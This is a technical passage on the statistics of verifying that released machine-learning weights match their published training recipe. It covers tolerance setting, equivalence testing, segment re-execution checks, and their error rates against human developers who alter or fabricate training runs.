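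A prediction interval controls only the average false-reject rate, like the rank rule. For 95% confidence about the true rate, the verifier needs a wider tolerance interval, which covers a stated proportion of the whole population. The textbook chapter *Constructing Statistical Intervals Assuming a Normal Distribution Using Simple Tabulations* gives factors for all three kinds of interval. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-reject rate, the verifier sets the tolerance this many standard deviations above the mean:

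| Reproductions | 5% on average | At most 5%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.91 |
| 25 | 1.74 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 1.93 |

If the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, both factors would be 1.645. Small samples require a wider tolerance mainly because they give a poor estimate of *s*. With five runs, the second guarantee requires a tolerance two and a half times as far from the mean as it would be if both values were known.

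The normal formula can give any false-reject rate from a small sample. With ten runs, a verifier can claim a 1% rate by setting the tolerance 2.96 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the rank rule needs 99 runs. But the claim depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, which the verifier can't determine from ten runs.

Outliers, such as the two failed runs in PolyPythias, can push the true false-reject rate far above the intended one. Suppose one honest run in five suffers a loss spike and ends with a much higher loss. Ten reproductions have an 11% chance of including no such run. A tolerance meant to reject 1% of honest releases would then reject every honest release with a spike, and the true false-reject rate would be about 21%.

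Suppose that two of the ten reproductions had spikes, which raised their loss by an amount *D* much larger than the ordinary spread. The mean is then 0.2*D* above the ordinary level and the standard deviation is 0.42*D*, so the 5% tolerance is 1.01*D* above the ordinary level. Any release, altered or not, will pass if its loss is no higher than that of the spiked runs. The rank rule gives a tolerance about as loose for this sample, but its average false-reject rate is 1/11 with or without spikes.

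### Distances between pairs of runs

Unlike a benchmark score, a weight distance is computed from two models, so the distances among a set of reproductions are not independent. Twenty-five reproductions form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs but are only 25 independent training runs. A verifier who treated the 300 distances as independent would wrongly conclude that there were enough observations for a 1% false-reject rate with 95% confidence, which requires 299.

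Each run appears in 24 of the 300 distances. If one run is unusually far from the rest, the 95th percentile may describe only that run, because its distances make up 8% of the total. To estimate roughly how much information is lost because distances share runs, suppose that each distance is a constant plus a separate contribution from each of its two runs. The average of the 300 distances then has 24 times the variance it would have if they were independent, so it is only as precise as an average of 12.5 independent distances.

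The remedy is to reduce the distances to one number per model:

1. Put the released model and the *n* reproductions in a single pool.
2. For each model in turn, compute its average distance from all the others.
3. Reject the release if its average is the largest.

The verifier computes this leave-one-out statistic the same way for all *n* + 1 models, so the rank rule applies and the false-reject rate is 1/(*n* + 1). For this to hold, each reproduction's average has to include the released model.

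Chang and colleagues, for example, fully reran the training of a one-billion-parameter language model twice. Both reruns were at a distance of 0.944 from the released model and 0.935 from each other. The released model's average distance from the other two is therefore 0.944, and each rerun's is about 0.940. The release is the most extreme of the three, but an honest release would be the most extreme one time in three, so *p* = 0.33 and the verifier has no grounds for suspicion.

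The 59-run guarantee does not carry over to leave-one-out averages. These averages are exchangeable, but they are not independent because any two of them share a distance. For methods that recompute every score from the whole pool, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial statistic for which the high-confidence guarantee fails. With this statistic and a nominal 5% rate, nearly one in twenty large samples gives a rule that rejects every new honest run. The researchers add that ordinary statistics may behave much better.

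A verifier who needs the stronger guarantee can use one reproduction as a fixed reference and measure every other model's distance from it. With the reference fixed, those distances are independent, so 60 runs (one reference and 59 others) are enough for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. However, the whole test then depends on one run, which might be unusual.

### Testing several statistics at once

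A verifier will usually want to check more than one statistic, since a change in the weights can affect one but not another. But each additional test adds another chance of rejecting an honest release, as with the ten benchmarks for the original BERT.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-reject rate by the number of tests. With ten tests and an overall rate of 5%, each test can have a rate of at most 0.5%. The rank rule then requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.005, or at least 199 reproductions. The correction is valid however the test statistics are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they are correlated, as benchmark scores often are.

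The high-confidence guarantee also requires more runs when the verifier sets several tolerances. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* warns that Wilks' formula takes a different form when an analyst sets limits on two or more outputs at once. If the verifier sets ten one-sided tolerances, each at the largest value among the reproductions, 311 runs are enough for 95% confidence that the overall false-reject rate is at most 5%, compared with 59 runs for a single tolerance.

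The verifier can use fewer reproductions by combining the statistics before ranking the models. The pool again contains the released model and all the reproductions. For each of the ten statistics, the verifier subtracts the pool's mean from each model's value and divides the result by the pool's standard deviation. Each model's score is the largest of its ten standardized values, ignoring their signs. The verifier rejects the release if its score is the highest in the pool.

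There is now only one test, so 19 reproductions are enough for an average false-reject rate of 5%. With the same 19 reproductions, the test detects values that are suspiciously low as well as high. Using ranks instead of standardized values would work poorly, because as many as ten models could each rank first on a different statistic and tie for the highest score.

The verifier must compute the means and standard deviations from the reproductions and the released model together. In a group of ten, an extreme member shifts the mean and widens the spread, so no member can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the group's mean. A released model left out of the group has no such limit, so it would have the highest score too often, even if it had been trained as claimed.

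#### The precedent from climate modelling

Climate scientists have used a test of this kind for years. When they move a climate model to a new computer or compiler, rounding differences grow until the output no longer matches, and they have to decide whether the model still simulates the same climate. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, describe the procedure:

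1. Run the trusted version many times, changing the initial temperatures very slightly (by about 10⁻¹⁴) each time.
2. Average each output variable over the globe.
3. Convert the correlated variables into uncorrelated combinations, called principal components, and keep those that explain most of the variation.
4. Run the new version three times. A component fails in a run if it is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the trusted mean.
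5. Reject the new version if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The scientists choose the cut-off in step 4 to give the desired false-reject rate for the whole procedure, so they don't need to correct for the number of components. *HECT* (Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with 350 trusted runs and 50 components. That many runs are feasible because each covers only nine time steps, or 4.5 hours of simulated weather.

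Verifying released weights is harder because the developer supplies one model, not three, and the verifier can't require a failure to recur in a second run before counting it.

The climate work also shows what goes wrong when the reference group is too small. With few runs, principal component analysis tends to overestimate the largest variances and underestimate the smallest. To a first approximation, the expected estimate of a component's variance *λᵢ* from *n* runs is:

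*λᵢ* × [1 + (1/*n*) × Σ *λⱼ* / (*λᵢ* − *λⱼ*)]

where the sum covers all the other components *j*. Suppose there are two components with true variances of 2 and 1. With ten runs, the expected estimates are 2.2 and 0.8. The tolerance is then too loose for the first component and too tight for the second. These errors do not cancel, since the first hides real changes and the second causes false rejects. Price-Broncucia and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the number of runs with this bias in mind.

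Compressing the output can also hide the change the test is meant to find. In an ocean model, averaging over the globe erased the effects of some changed settings. Dalmasso and colleagues propose training a classifier to tell trusted runs from new ones with less averaging, but their paper describes only planned experiments.

### When the release and the reproductions are not exchangeable

All these run counts are based on the assumption that an honest release is exchangeable with the reproductions. Training more reproductions does not make that assumption true. The most likely reasons for it to fail are that the developer did not disclose a setting or chose the release from several runs.

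#### Undisclosed settings

If the developer leaves out a setting, every reproduction differs from the release in the same way. Suppose the missing setting shifts a normally distributed statistic by one standard deviation. With 25 reproductions, the probability that the honest release exceeds them all rises from 3.8% to about 19%. With a shift of two standard deviations, it is about one half. The original BERT might fail for this reason, because Sellam and colleagues did not have its exact training data.

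Comparing the reproductions with one another can't reveal the problem, because they agree as closely as they would with the correct setting. A verifier can look for it by asking the developer to rerun the published recipe, or by comparing early checkpoints from the original run with the reproductions.

#### A release chosen as the best of several runs

Developers often train a model several times and publish the best result. Even if every run follows the recipe exactly, the published one is not a typical draw from the null distribution.

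Suppose the developer trained *m* models and released the one with the highest benchmark score, and the verifier trained *n* reproductions. All *m* + *n* runs are exchangeable before the selection, so the highest-scoring run is one of the developer's, and therefore the released model, with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). With 25 reproductions, the released model beats all of them 3.8% of the time if the developer trained one model, 16.7% if the developer trained five and 28.6% if the developer trained ten. A verifier who treats an unusually high score as a sign of undisclosed data would reject many of these honest releases.

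Selection has the opposite effect on a test that rejects only low scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. An alteration could lower that run's score by that much, and the score would still be average for an honest run.

If the developer discloses that it released the best of *m* runs, the verifier can repeat the selection by training groups of *m* models and comparing the release with the best model from each group. A 5% false-reject rate requires 19 groups, or 19*m* runs, which is 95 runs when *m* = 5. Comparing the release with all *n* individual reproductions takes just as many runs, since *m*/(*m* + *n*) ≤ 0.05 also requires *n* ≥ 19*m*.

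A test statistic that is independent of the selection criterion needs no adjustment for selection. For example, if the developer chose the release by its benchmark score, and that score is unrelated to how far a run's weights are from those of other runs, the release is still exchangeable with the reproductions on weight distance. The verifier can check the reproductions for a relationship between score and distance, but with a small sample will detect only a strong one.

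Abandoning runs that go wrong is also a form of selection. A developer who restarts training after every loss spike will never release a model whose training run had one, so including reproductions with spikes makes the tolerance too loose. The recipe should therefore state the rule for stopping or restarting a run, and the verifier should apply the same rule to every reproduction.

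## False accepts and their trade-off against false rejects

Reproductions are enough to set a false-reject rate. The false-accept rate also depends on how far a particular alteration moves the test statistic.

### Power against a stated alteration

Suppose the statistic *T* is normally distributed across honest releases, and the verifier measures it in standard deviations from its mean. The tolerance *z* is then 1.645 for a false-reject rate of 5%, and 2.326 for 1%. If an alteration raises *T* by *μ* standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged, the altered release passes with probability:

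false-accept rate = Φ(*z* − *μ*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For a shift of two standard deviations and a 5% false-reject rate, the false-accept rate is Φ(−0.355), or 36%.

| Shift caused by the alteration | False accepts at 5% false rejects | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 74% | 91% | 98% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% | 86% |
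| 3 | 9% | 25% | 54% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Finding the shift is usually the hard part. Nguyen and colleagues derive it for one kind of tampering, in which a dishonest trainer reverses the sign of a random share *s* of the gradient's entries at every step. Their statistic, called the effective signal, is the square of the average entry divided by the average squared entry. Reversing signs doesn't change the squares, but it multiplies the average entry by (1 − 2*s*), so the effective signal is multiplied by (1 − 2*s*)².

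The verifier rejects a run whose effective signal is below 40% of the verifier's own. Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, which passes, and reversing 30% leaves 16%, which fails. Runs are predicted to start failing when between 14% and 18% of signs are reversed, depending on the type of model. In experiments, the check caught every run with 30% or 50% of signs reversed. At 10%, it caught no runs for two types of model and 29% of runs for the third. The check therefore detects sign flipping reliably only when enough of the signs are reversed.

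Where no such formula exists, a verifier can measure power by altering some reproductions on purpose and counting how many the test rejects. The result applies only to alterations of the same kind and size.

### The trade-off curve

Plotting the false-accept rate against the false-reject rate for one alteration gives a curve. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines the best possible curve, called the trade-off function. Given the distributions of honest and altered results, this function gives the lowest false-accept rate that any test can achieve at each false-reject rate *α*. The paper is about differential privacy, which limits how much a published result reveals about any one person's data, but the same mathematics applies here.

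The curve never rises as *α* increases, and it never lies above 1 − *α*, because a verifier could do that well by ignoring the release and rejecting at random with probability *α*. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test rejects a release when it is sufficiently more probable under the altered distribution than under the honest one. When the two distributions are normal with equal spread, this means rejecting when *T* exceeds a tolerance, so no other rule based on *T* can improve on the figures in the table. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the formula for this curve as Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) − *μ*).

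The curve is also convex, so each further cut of the same size in the false-reject rate adds more false accepts than the last. For a shift of two standard deviations, lowering the false-reject rate by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 0.36 points of false accepts when the rate is near 5%, and about 1.4 points when it is near 1%. The two error rates also can't both be small. Dong and colleagues note that their sum is at least one minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. That distance is 68% for a two-standard-deviation shift, so the error rates add up to at least 32%. They reach this minimum when the tolerance is halfway between the two means, where each is 16%.

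Two statistics are comparable only at the same false-reject rate. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, a standard anomaly detector seemed to outperform their detector on two of three types of model, but it rejected 24% and 13% of honest runs, while theirs rejected at most 1.5%. Once they had tuned every detector to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, theirs scored higher on all three types. With verifiers' reference runs not used in the tuning, the average false-reject rates still exceeded that limit, at 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6%, mostly because one reference run for each type of model was atypical.

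Differential privacy also limits the power of some tests. If a developer trains with (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy, a test with false-reject rate *α* can detect a change to one person's record with probability at most e^*ε* × *α* + *δ*. With *ε* = 1, a negligible *δ* and a 5% false-reject rate, that is 13.6%, however many reproductions the verifier trains. This limit applies to a verifier who sees only the released weights, but one who also has the seeds for the privacy noise can exceed it by repeating the training steps.

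### When no tolerance is adequate

Fang and colleagues study single training updates to prove that honest training sets a minimum tolerance and forgeries set a maximum. They measure each update's distance from the average honest update. The probability that an honest update falls within a given distance grows continuously from zero to one as the distance increases, so there is a smallest distance that gives exactly the required acceptance rate. The proof works for all commonly used weight distances, including cosine distance.

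They assume that forged updates also follow a continuous distribution, so the same argument gives the largest tolerance that keeps the false-accept rate at or below a limit *λ*.

In the normal example, the smallest tolerance is *z*, and the largest is *μ* minus the corresponding value for *λ*. If both error limits are 5%:

- For a shift of two standard deviations, the tolerance must be at least 1.645 and at most 0.355, so no tolerance works.
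- For a shift of four, anything from 1.645 to 2.355 works. Fang and colleagues recommend the lower end, where false accepts are about 0.9%.

The two limits meet at a shift of 3.29. For smaller shifts, adjusting the tolerance only trades false accepts for false rejects, so the verifier has to find a more sensitive statistic, reduce the variation between honest runs or accept a higher error rate.

These proofs establish that the boundaries exist but don't provide a way to calculate them. The honest noise depends on the developer's hardware and software, and Fang and colleagues regard constructing the tightest valid tolerance as an open problem. A more basic weakness is that the upper boundary depends on an assumed distribution of forgeries, which forgers don't have to follow.

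### Developers who know the tolerance

Power calculations treat the alteration as fixed in advance, but a dishonest developer can choose it after the test is designed. Fang and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the tolerance and how the verifier chooses which updates to check. Researchers have exploited loose tolerances to get false training records accepted.

An average false-accept rate over many alterations can be low even if one of them usually works. Nguyen and colleagues tested three attacks at three severities each. Over all nine combinations, their complete system accepted between 3.7% and 5.7% of dishonest runs, depending on the type of model. But it accepted between 31% and 47% of runs in which the developer had fabricated only the last tenth of training. A developer who had read these results would choose that attack, making the average irrelevant. The researchers also point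 out that none of their attackers adapted to the test, so one that did might succeed more often.

A developer who can compute *T* can train altered models until one passes. An alteration that shifts *T* by three standard deviations passes about 9% of the time at a 5% false-reject rate. If the developer trains ten models with this alteration in independent runs, the chance that at least one passes is 60%.

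The verifier can choose the reproductions' seeds and the test questions after the developer has committed to a release, so that the developer can't check a candidate against the exact test. This helps only a little, because anyone with enough compute to run the recipe can still estimate the null distribution, and with it the approximate tolerance. It is safer to report the worst case, meaning the highest false-accept rate over every alteration in a stated class, such as all weight edits above a certain size. The smallest detectable edit calculated earlier for ResNet-20 is not a worst case, because it assumes that the edit's direction is unrelated to the training noise.

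### Noisy recipes and small samples

The developer also chooses the recipe, which affects the width of the null distribution. If one set of training settings makes honest runs vary twice as much as another, an alteration that would have shifted *T* by two standard deviations shifts it by only one. At a 5% false-reject rate, the false-accept rate then rises from 36% to 74%. The developer can gain this advantage without lying about the recipe.

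Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect of noise on one of their image classifiers, whose GPU operations were not exactly repeatable. Their verifier reruns short stretches of its own training and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error, subject to a minimum. Errors are measured relative to the distance the weights moved, so a stretch that the developer never computed has an error of 1. The tolerances for this classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case, where the tolerance was 0.65, a stretch passed with an error of 0.58 even though only 35 of its 50 steps had been computed.

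A verifier can guard against this by announcing a maximum tolerance in advance. If honest runs vary too much to meet it, the verifier should report that the recipe cannot be verified with this test, rather than pass the model.

With few reproductions, the tolerance also has to be wider, so more altered releases pass. The table shows how many pass at an average false-reject rate of 5%.

| Reproductions | False accepts, shift of 2 | False accepts, shift of 3 |
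|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 27% |
| 10 | 45% | 16% |
| 25 | 40% | 11% |
| Distribution known exactly | 36% | 9% |

If the verifier has five reproductions and wants 95% confidence that the true false-reject rate is no more than 5%, the tolerance must be even wider. An alteration with a shift of two then passes about 86% of the time. Protecting honest developers against an unlucky sample of reproductions can leave the verifier with little power to detect alterations.

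### Equivalence testing

In the tests described so far, the release passes unless there is evidence against it, so a verifier who collects less evidence passes more releases. Equivalence testing instead starts from the null hypothesis that the release deviates by at least *D*, a margin chosen in advance, and the verifier accepts only if the data rule that out. The method comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original.

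*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) adapts the method to training runs using two one-sided tests, one to rule out a deviation of +*D* or more and one to rule out a deviation of −*D* or less. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*D* and +*D*.

They compare two training methods, but the idea carries over to a single release. Let *x* be its benchmark score and *x̄* the average score of *n* reproductions, whose standard deviation is 0.5 points. The 90% interval for the release's deviation from the recipe's true average is:

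(*x* − *x̄*) ± *t* × 0.5 / √*n*

With five reproductions, *t* is 2.13 and the interval extends 0.48 points each way. With 25, *t* is 1.71 and the interval extends 0.17 points each way. If *D* = 1.5, the verifier therefore accepts a release within 1.02 points of the reproductions' average when there are five reproductions, and within 1.33 points when there are 25. An ordinary test with a 5% false-reject rate uses the prediction interval instead, so its tolerance shrinks as the number of reproductions grows.

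| Reproductions | Ordinary test accepts within | Equivalence test accepts within |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 points | Never accepts |
| 5 | 1.52 points | 1.02 points |
| 25 | 1.05 points | 1.33 points |

If a release really is 1.5 points from the recipe's average, the ordinary test with five reproductions accepts it about 43% of the time. The equivalence test accepts it at most 5% of the time if the scores are roughly normal. But the equivalence test rejects honest releases more often when the verifier has few reproductions, about 7% of them with five compared with about 1% with 25.

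A confidence interval for the mean is the right tolerance here, though it would be wrong for an ordinary test. The release's score is known, so only the recipe's average is uncertain, and the margin *D* allows for an honest run to differ from that average.

The result describes the released model. It would be harder to show that the process behind the release has the same average as the recipe, because the release is a single sample from that process. The interval would then have to include the release's own run-to-run variation. Even with unlimited reproductions, it would extend 0.82 points each way, and about 18% of honest releases would fail. The developer would have to supply more models to lower that failure rate.

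When the developer can do so, Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs needed on each side. With a spread of *σ*, a desired probability *P* of accepting two truly identical processes, and *z*(*q*) for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*, it is:

*n* ≥ 2*σ*² × [*z*(0.95) + *z*((1 + *P*)/2)]² / *D*²

For *σ* = 0.5, *D* = 0.5 and *P* = 80%, the formula gives 18 runs on each side. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. The researchers don't trust the formula for fewer than five runs and advise rounding smaller answers up to five.

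Two or three runs are almost never enough to show that two methods are equivalent. Knopov and Shvai give the example of an earlier study that trained two models with each of two methods and failed to show equivalence. They calculate that, given the spread of the results, the study had only about a 3% chance of succeeding even if the methods were identical. It would have needed about 12 runs per method for an 80% chance. That estimate is very uncertain because it takes the spread from only four runs.

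Estimating the spread from a small pilot study often leads to too few runs. Knopov and Shvai tested this with 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They ran pilots of five models per group, used each pilot's spread to calculate how many runs the full test needed, and then carried out that test. They aimed for an 80% success rate but got 60% to 66%. Using a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised the rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

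A small set of reproductions can easily miss rare failed runs. Knopov and Shvai warn that a test can then certify equivalence much more often than its stated error rate allows.

### Choosing the margin

The developer benefits from a large *D*, so somebody else should set it before seeing the release. This could sensibly be whoever would bear the consequences of a false accept, such as a customer or a regulator. Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, and insist that choosing it is not a statistical question.

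Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, took their margin from the spread between seeds instead. They audited released image classifiers whose developers had tried to remove the influence of some training data. Without changing the trained weights, they recomputed some stored averages that the networks use to rescale their internal values, then measured how much each model's published accuracy changed. Their margin was 1.2 percentage points, the median spread between seeds in the main release. The change exceeded this margin for 47 of 221 models. It exceeded a margin of 1.0 points for 56 models and a margin of 1.5 points for 31.

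A margin based on the spread between seeds has a drawback for verification, because it grows with the noise in the recipe. A margin based on consequences does not, but it may be impossible to meet. If that margin, *D*, equals one standard deviation of honest scores, 32% of honest releases lie outside it, and more reproductions will not help them pass. Some benchmarks are too noisy for any useful margin. Knopov and Shvai analysed the 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues had trained and found a spread of 6.1 points on RTE, a small language task. Certifying equivalence to within one point would take 636 runs per method, compared with 27 for five points.

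Shen and Li use a third verdict, "unresolved", when the confidence interval crosses the margin. To check what their test could detect, they added known shifts to their data. For one group of models, the test could not distinguish a three-point shift from no shift, so they withdrew their verdict on that group. A verifier with too few reproductions should also report "unresolved", which is more accurate than either accusing the developer or certifying the release.

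Their results also show why a verifier should test the exact file that the developer released. One removal method's mean shift of 0.83 points was equivalent to zero, but 8 of its 45 models were outside the margin. Similarly, certifying a developer's training process on average would not certify every model it produces.

Any alteration that changes the score by less than *D* can pass. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, a margin of 1.5 points allows a net loss of almost 150 correct answers, all of which could be on one subject. Setting a margin on weight distance would also require knowing how small a change to the weights must be to be harmless.

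### How many rejections are real

The false-reject rate is the share of honest releases that fail. It is easy to mistake for the share of failed releases that are honest, which also depends on how common alterations are. Imagine 100,000 releases, of which one in 1,000 is altered, and a test with 80% power and a 5% false-reject rate:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
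| Honest | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 rejections (1.6%) are of altered releases. The test is still informative, because a rejection multiplies the odds that a release is altered by 80%/5% = 16, but those odds start at 1 to 999. A pass lowers the probability of an alteration from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700.

Lowering the false-reject rate makes each rejection more likely to be correct but lets more altered releases through. If the statistic is normal and the test catches an alteration 80% of the time at a 5% false-reject rate, it would catch the same alteration about 56% of the time at a 1% rate and 27% at 0.1%. The share of rejected releases that are actually altered would rise to about 5% and 21%, respectively. Even at the 0.1% rate, most rejected releases would be honest, and the test would miss nearly three-quarters of altered releases.

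The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If one release in ten were altered, 64% of the releases rejected at a 5% false-reject rate would actually be altered. A verifier who tests only releases already under suspicion is closer to this second case than one who tests every release.

The best tolerance minimises the total expected harm from false accepts and false rejects, so it depends on the base rate of altered releases and on how much harm each error does. It lies at the point on the trade-off curve where a small change in tolerance adds as much expected harm from one error as it removes from the other. For an alteration with a two-standard-deviation shift and a base rate of one in 1,000, a 5% false-reject rate is optimal only if accepting an altered release is about 275 times as harmful as rejecting an honest one. A 1% rate is optimal if it is about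 70 times as harmful. The 5% convention is therefore reasonable for a model that will run critical equipment, but probably too strict for a small research model, where rejecting an honest release may do more harm than accepting an altered one.

### After a rejection

If alterations are rare, a rejection is not enough to support an accusation. It should lead to an investigation that first checks the ordinary causes already described, such as a missing setting.

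Training more reproductions and repeating the same test corrects for an unlucky sample of reproductions, but an honest release that happened to be unusual will still be unusual the second time. The follow-up needs evidence that doesn't share the first test's errors, such as an unrelated statistic or intermediate checkpoints that the verifier can recompute. If a second test is independent of the first and has the same error rates, failing both raises the probability of an alteration from 1.6% to 20%, and failing a third such test raises it to 80%. Requiring three failures also lowers the overall power from 80% to 51%, so the verifier should keep the first test fairly sensitive and rely on the later ones to establish that the weights were altered.

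After a failed test, the developer should be able to correct the recipe or submit a new release, but unlimited private attempts would undermine the test. An altered release with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues propose a scheme in which a scientist whose run fails can submit another, but a public ledger permanently records every submission and its verdict.

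## Testing short segments of training instead of the whole run

A full rerun is a weak test mainly because training magnifies small differences over thousands of steps. If the developer saved checkpoints along the way, the verifier can start from one of them and redo only the next few steps, before the differences grow. Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check, and their errors after a single step were roughly a thousand times smaller than after a full rerun. The check requires the developer to keep many more records, and the verifier usually sees only a sample of the run.

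### The procedure

A segment is a short stretch of training between two saved checkpoints. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen and colleagues check segments as follows:

1. For each segment of *ℓ* steps, the developer saves the starting weights, the optimizer state (such as running averages of past gradients), the list of batches and the ending weights.
2. The developer publishes a hash of these records. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the records changes, so the developer can't alter them later without detection.
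3. A random number that did not exist until after publication picks *k* segments. The hash of a blockchain's next block can serve as this number.
4. The developer hands over the records for those segments. The verifier checks them against the published hash, loads each starting checkpoint and trains for *ℓ* steps on the listed batches.
5. The verifier computes the error of each segment and accepts the run if every error is below the tolerance.

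If *w* is the starting weights, *w*′ the developer's ending weights and *ŵ* the verifier's, the error is:

*e* = ‖*ŵ* − *w*′‖ / ‖*ŵ* − *w*‖

This is the gap between the two results as a fraction of the distance the weights moved.

Jia and colleagues check the largest weight changes in each epoch instead of a random sample. They argue that genuine updates tend to be small, so a forger's mistakes should show up most clearly in the large ones. But the developer's log then determines which segments the verifier checks, so a forger can avoid checks by keeping the fabricated changes small, which wouldn't work against random sampling. Choi and colleagues use both approaches, redoing every segment that looks suspicious and a random sample of the others.

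Shorter segments have smaller errors but require more storage. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers do anyway, kept the error well below that of a full rerun in the experiments of Jia and colleagues. For the smaller of their two classifiers, the error was also below that of a full rerun with deterministic routines.

### Calibrating the tolerance on one run

An honest run contains many segments, and the verifier can redo each one to measure how large honest errors are. The convolutional network of Nguyen and colleagues has 83 segments of 50 steps, and their multilayer perceptron has about 660. If all segment errors were exchangeable, one run could replace dozens of full reproductions.

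The more segments the verifier draws, the more calibration segments it needs, because an honest run fails if any drawn segment fails. Suppose the verifier sets the tolerance at the largest of *n* calibration errors and then draws *k* segments from the developer's run. An honest run is rejected if the largest of all *n* + *k* errors is among the drawn segments, which has probability *k*/(*n* + *k*). For a 5% false-reject rate, ten draws require 190 calibration segments, and 29 draws require 551.

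Segment errors aren't identically distributed, however. The experiments in *OVIG* compare gradients instead of weights, and the differences that arise without cheating are typically larger early in training. *OVIG* therefore calibrates its limits on a short early stretch and uses them for the rest of the run. This protects honest developers, but the limits are looser than necessary late in training, when a developer who plants a hidden behaviour has fewer remaining steps that might erase it.

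A verifier could set a separate tolerance for each phase of training, but each tolerance would then be based on fewer segments. Splitting the convolutional network's training into ten phases would leave about eight segments per phase, and with eight calibration segments the rank rule can't give a false-reject rate below 11%, even for a single draw.

Segments from the same run aren't independent either. They share hardware and data, and neighbouring segments have similar weights, which may amplify rounding noise by similar amounts. Jia and colleagues assume in their analysis that hardware noise is independent and identically distributed from step to step. Even if the noise is, the errors may not be, because they also depend on how the current weights amplify the noise.

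Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that differences between runs matter a great deal. Each of the convolutional network's tolerances, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, came from a single run. In the main experiment, three honest runs of the 300,000-parameter convolutional network failed the segment check, but no honest run failed when the researchers repeated the experiment twice with new verifier runs. Atypical reference runs also pushed the false-reject rate of their separate statistical screen above its 5% limit. The researchers recommend using several reference runs, because redoing more segments of one run would not reveal that it was atypical.

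Choi and colleagues also suggest rerunning a suspicious segment several times. All the reruns start from the developer's checkpoint, so the variation among them measures the noise at that point in training. If the hardware matches, the developer's result is exchangeable with the reruns, and 19 reruns are enough to test one segment at a 5% false-reject rate.

Even a low false-reject rate per segment can produce a high one per run. If a share *f* of honest segments would fail, an honest run tested on *k* segments fails with probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The highest rate in *OVIG*'s main test was 0.433% of single-step segments, with limits calibrated on 100 steps and applied to the next 3,000. At that rate, testing 29 segments per run would reject about 12% of honest runs.

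*OVIG* normally triples the limits as a safety margin. With that margin, the average false-reject rate was 0.055% when limits calibrated under one set of conditions were reused for another. But limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments from training on general instructions. At that rate, 29 draws would reject about 27% of honest runs, so the verifier should calibrate on the developer's own dataset.

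### What *SciCheck* detected

Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of small model, each in sizes of about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters. A multilayer perceptron classified particle-physics events, a convolutional network distinguished cats from dogs, and an autoencoder learned to reconstruct images of handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 runs by developers, and follow-up experiments with new verifiers brought the total to 2,700.

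For each combination of model type, size and seed, one verifier trained a reference run and then judged 15 honest runs and 45 dishonest ones. The verifier reran ten 50-step segments from each run, with the tolerance again set at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own segments.

Each dishonest developer reversed the signs of some gradient entries at every step, corrupted part of the training data, or stopped training early and fabricated the rest by repeatedly recording the last genuine checkpoint.

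| | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Reversed signs, accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrupted data, accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Last 10% fabricated, accepted | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Last 30% fabricated, accepted | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Last 50% fabricated, accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results are for the whole system, including the statistical screen, but the segment check accounted for almost all of the performance. On its own, the segment check matched the whole system on two kinds of model and did slightly better on the convolutional network, where the screen had added false rejects.

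The zeros for reversed signs and corrupted data are less impressive than they look because both kinds of tampering affected every step, so any segment the verifier drew would fail. The researchers did not test corrupting the data in only a few segments, which would have been much harder to catch.

Checking a run took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again. Most of that time went to the verifier's full-length reference run. Redoing the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, while fully retraining the models with 300,000 parameters took 6 to 25 seconds. The method therefore saves computing time only if the verifier can use one reference run for several submissions, or can calibrate the tolerance without a reference run.

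### The probability of drawing a fabricated segment

Suppose a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier draws *k* of them at random. Each draw lands on a genuine segment with probability at most 1 − *s*. If every fabricated segment fails when drawn, the probability that the run passes is at most:

(1 − *s*)ᵏ

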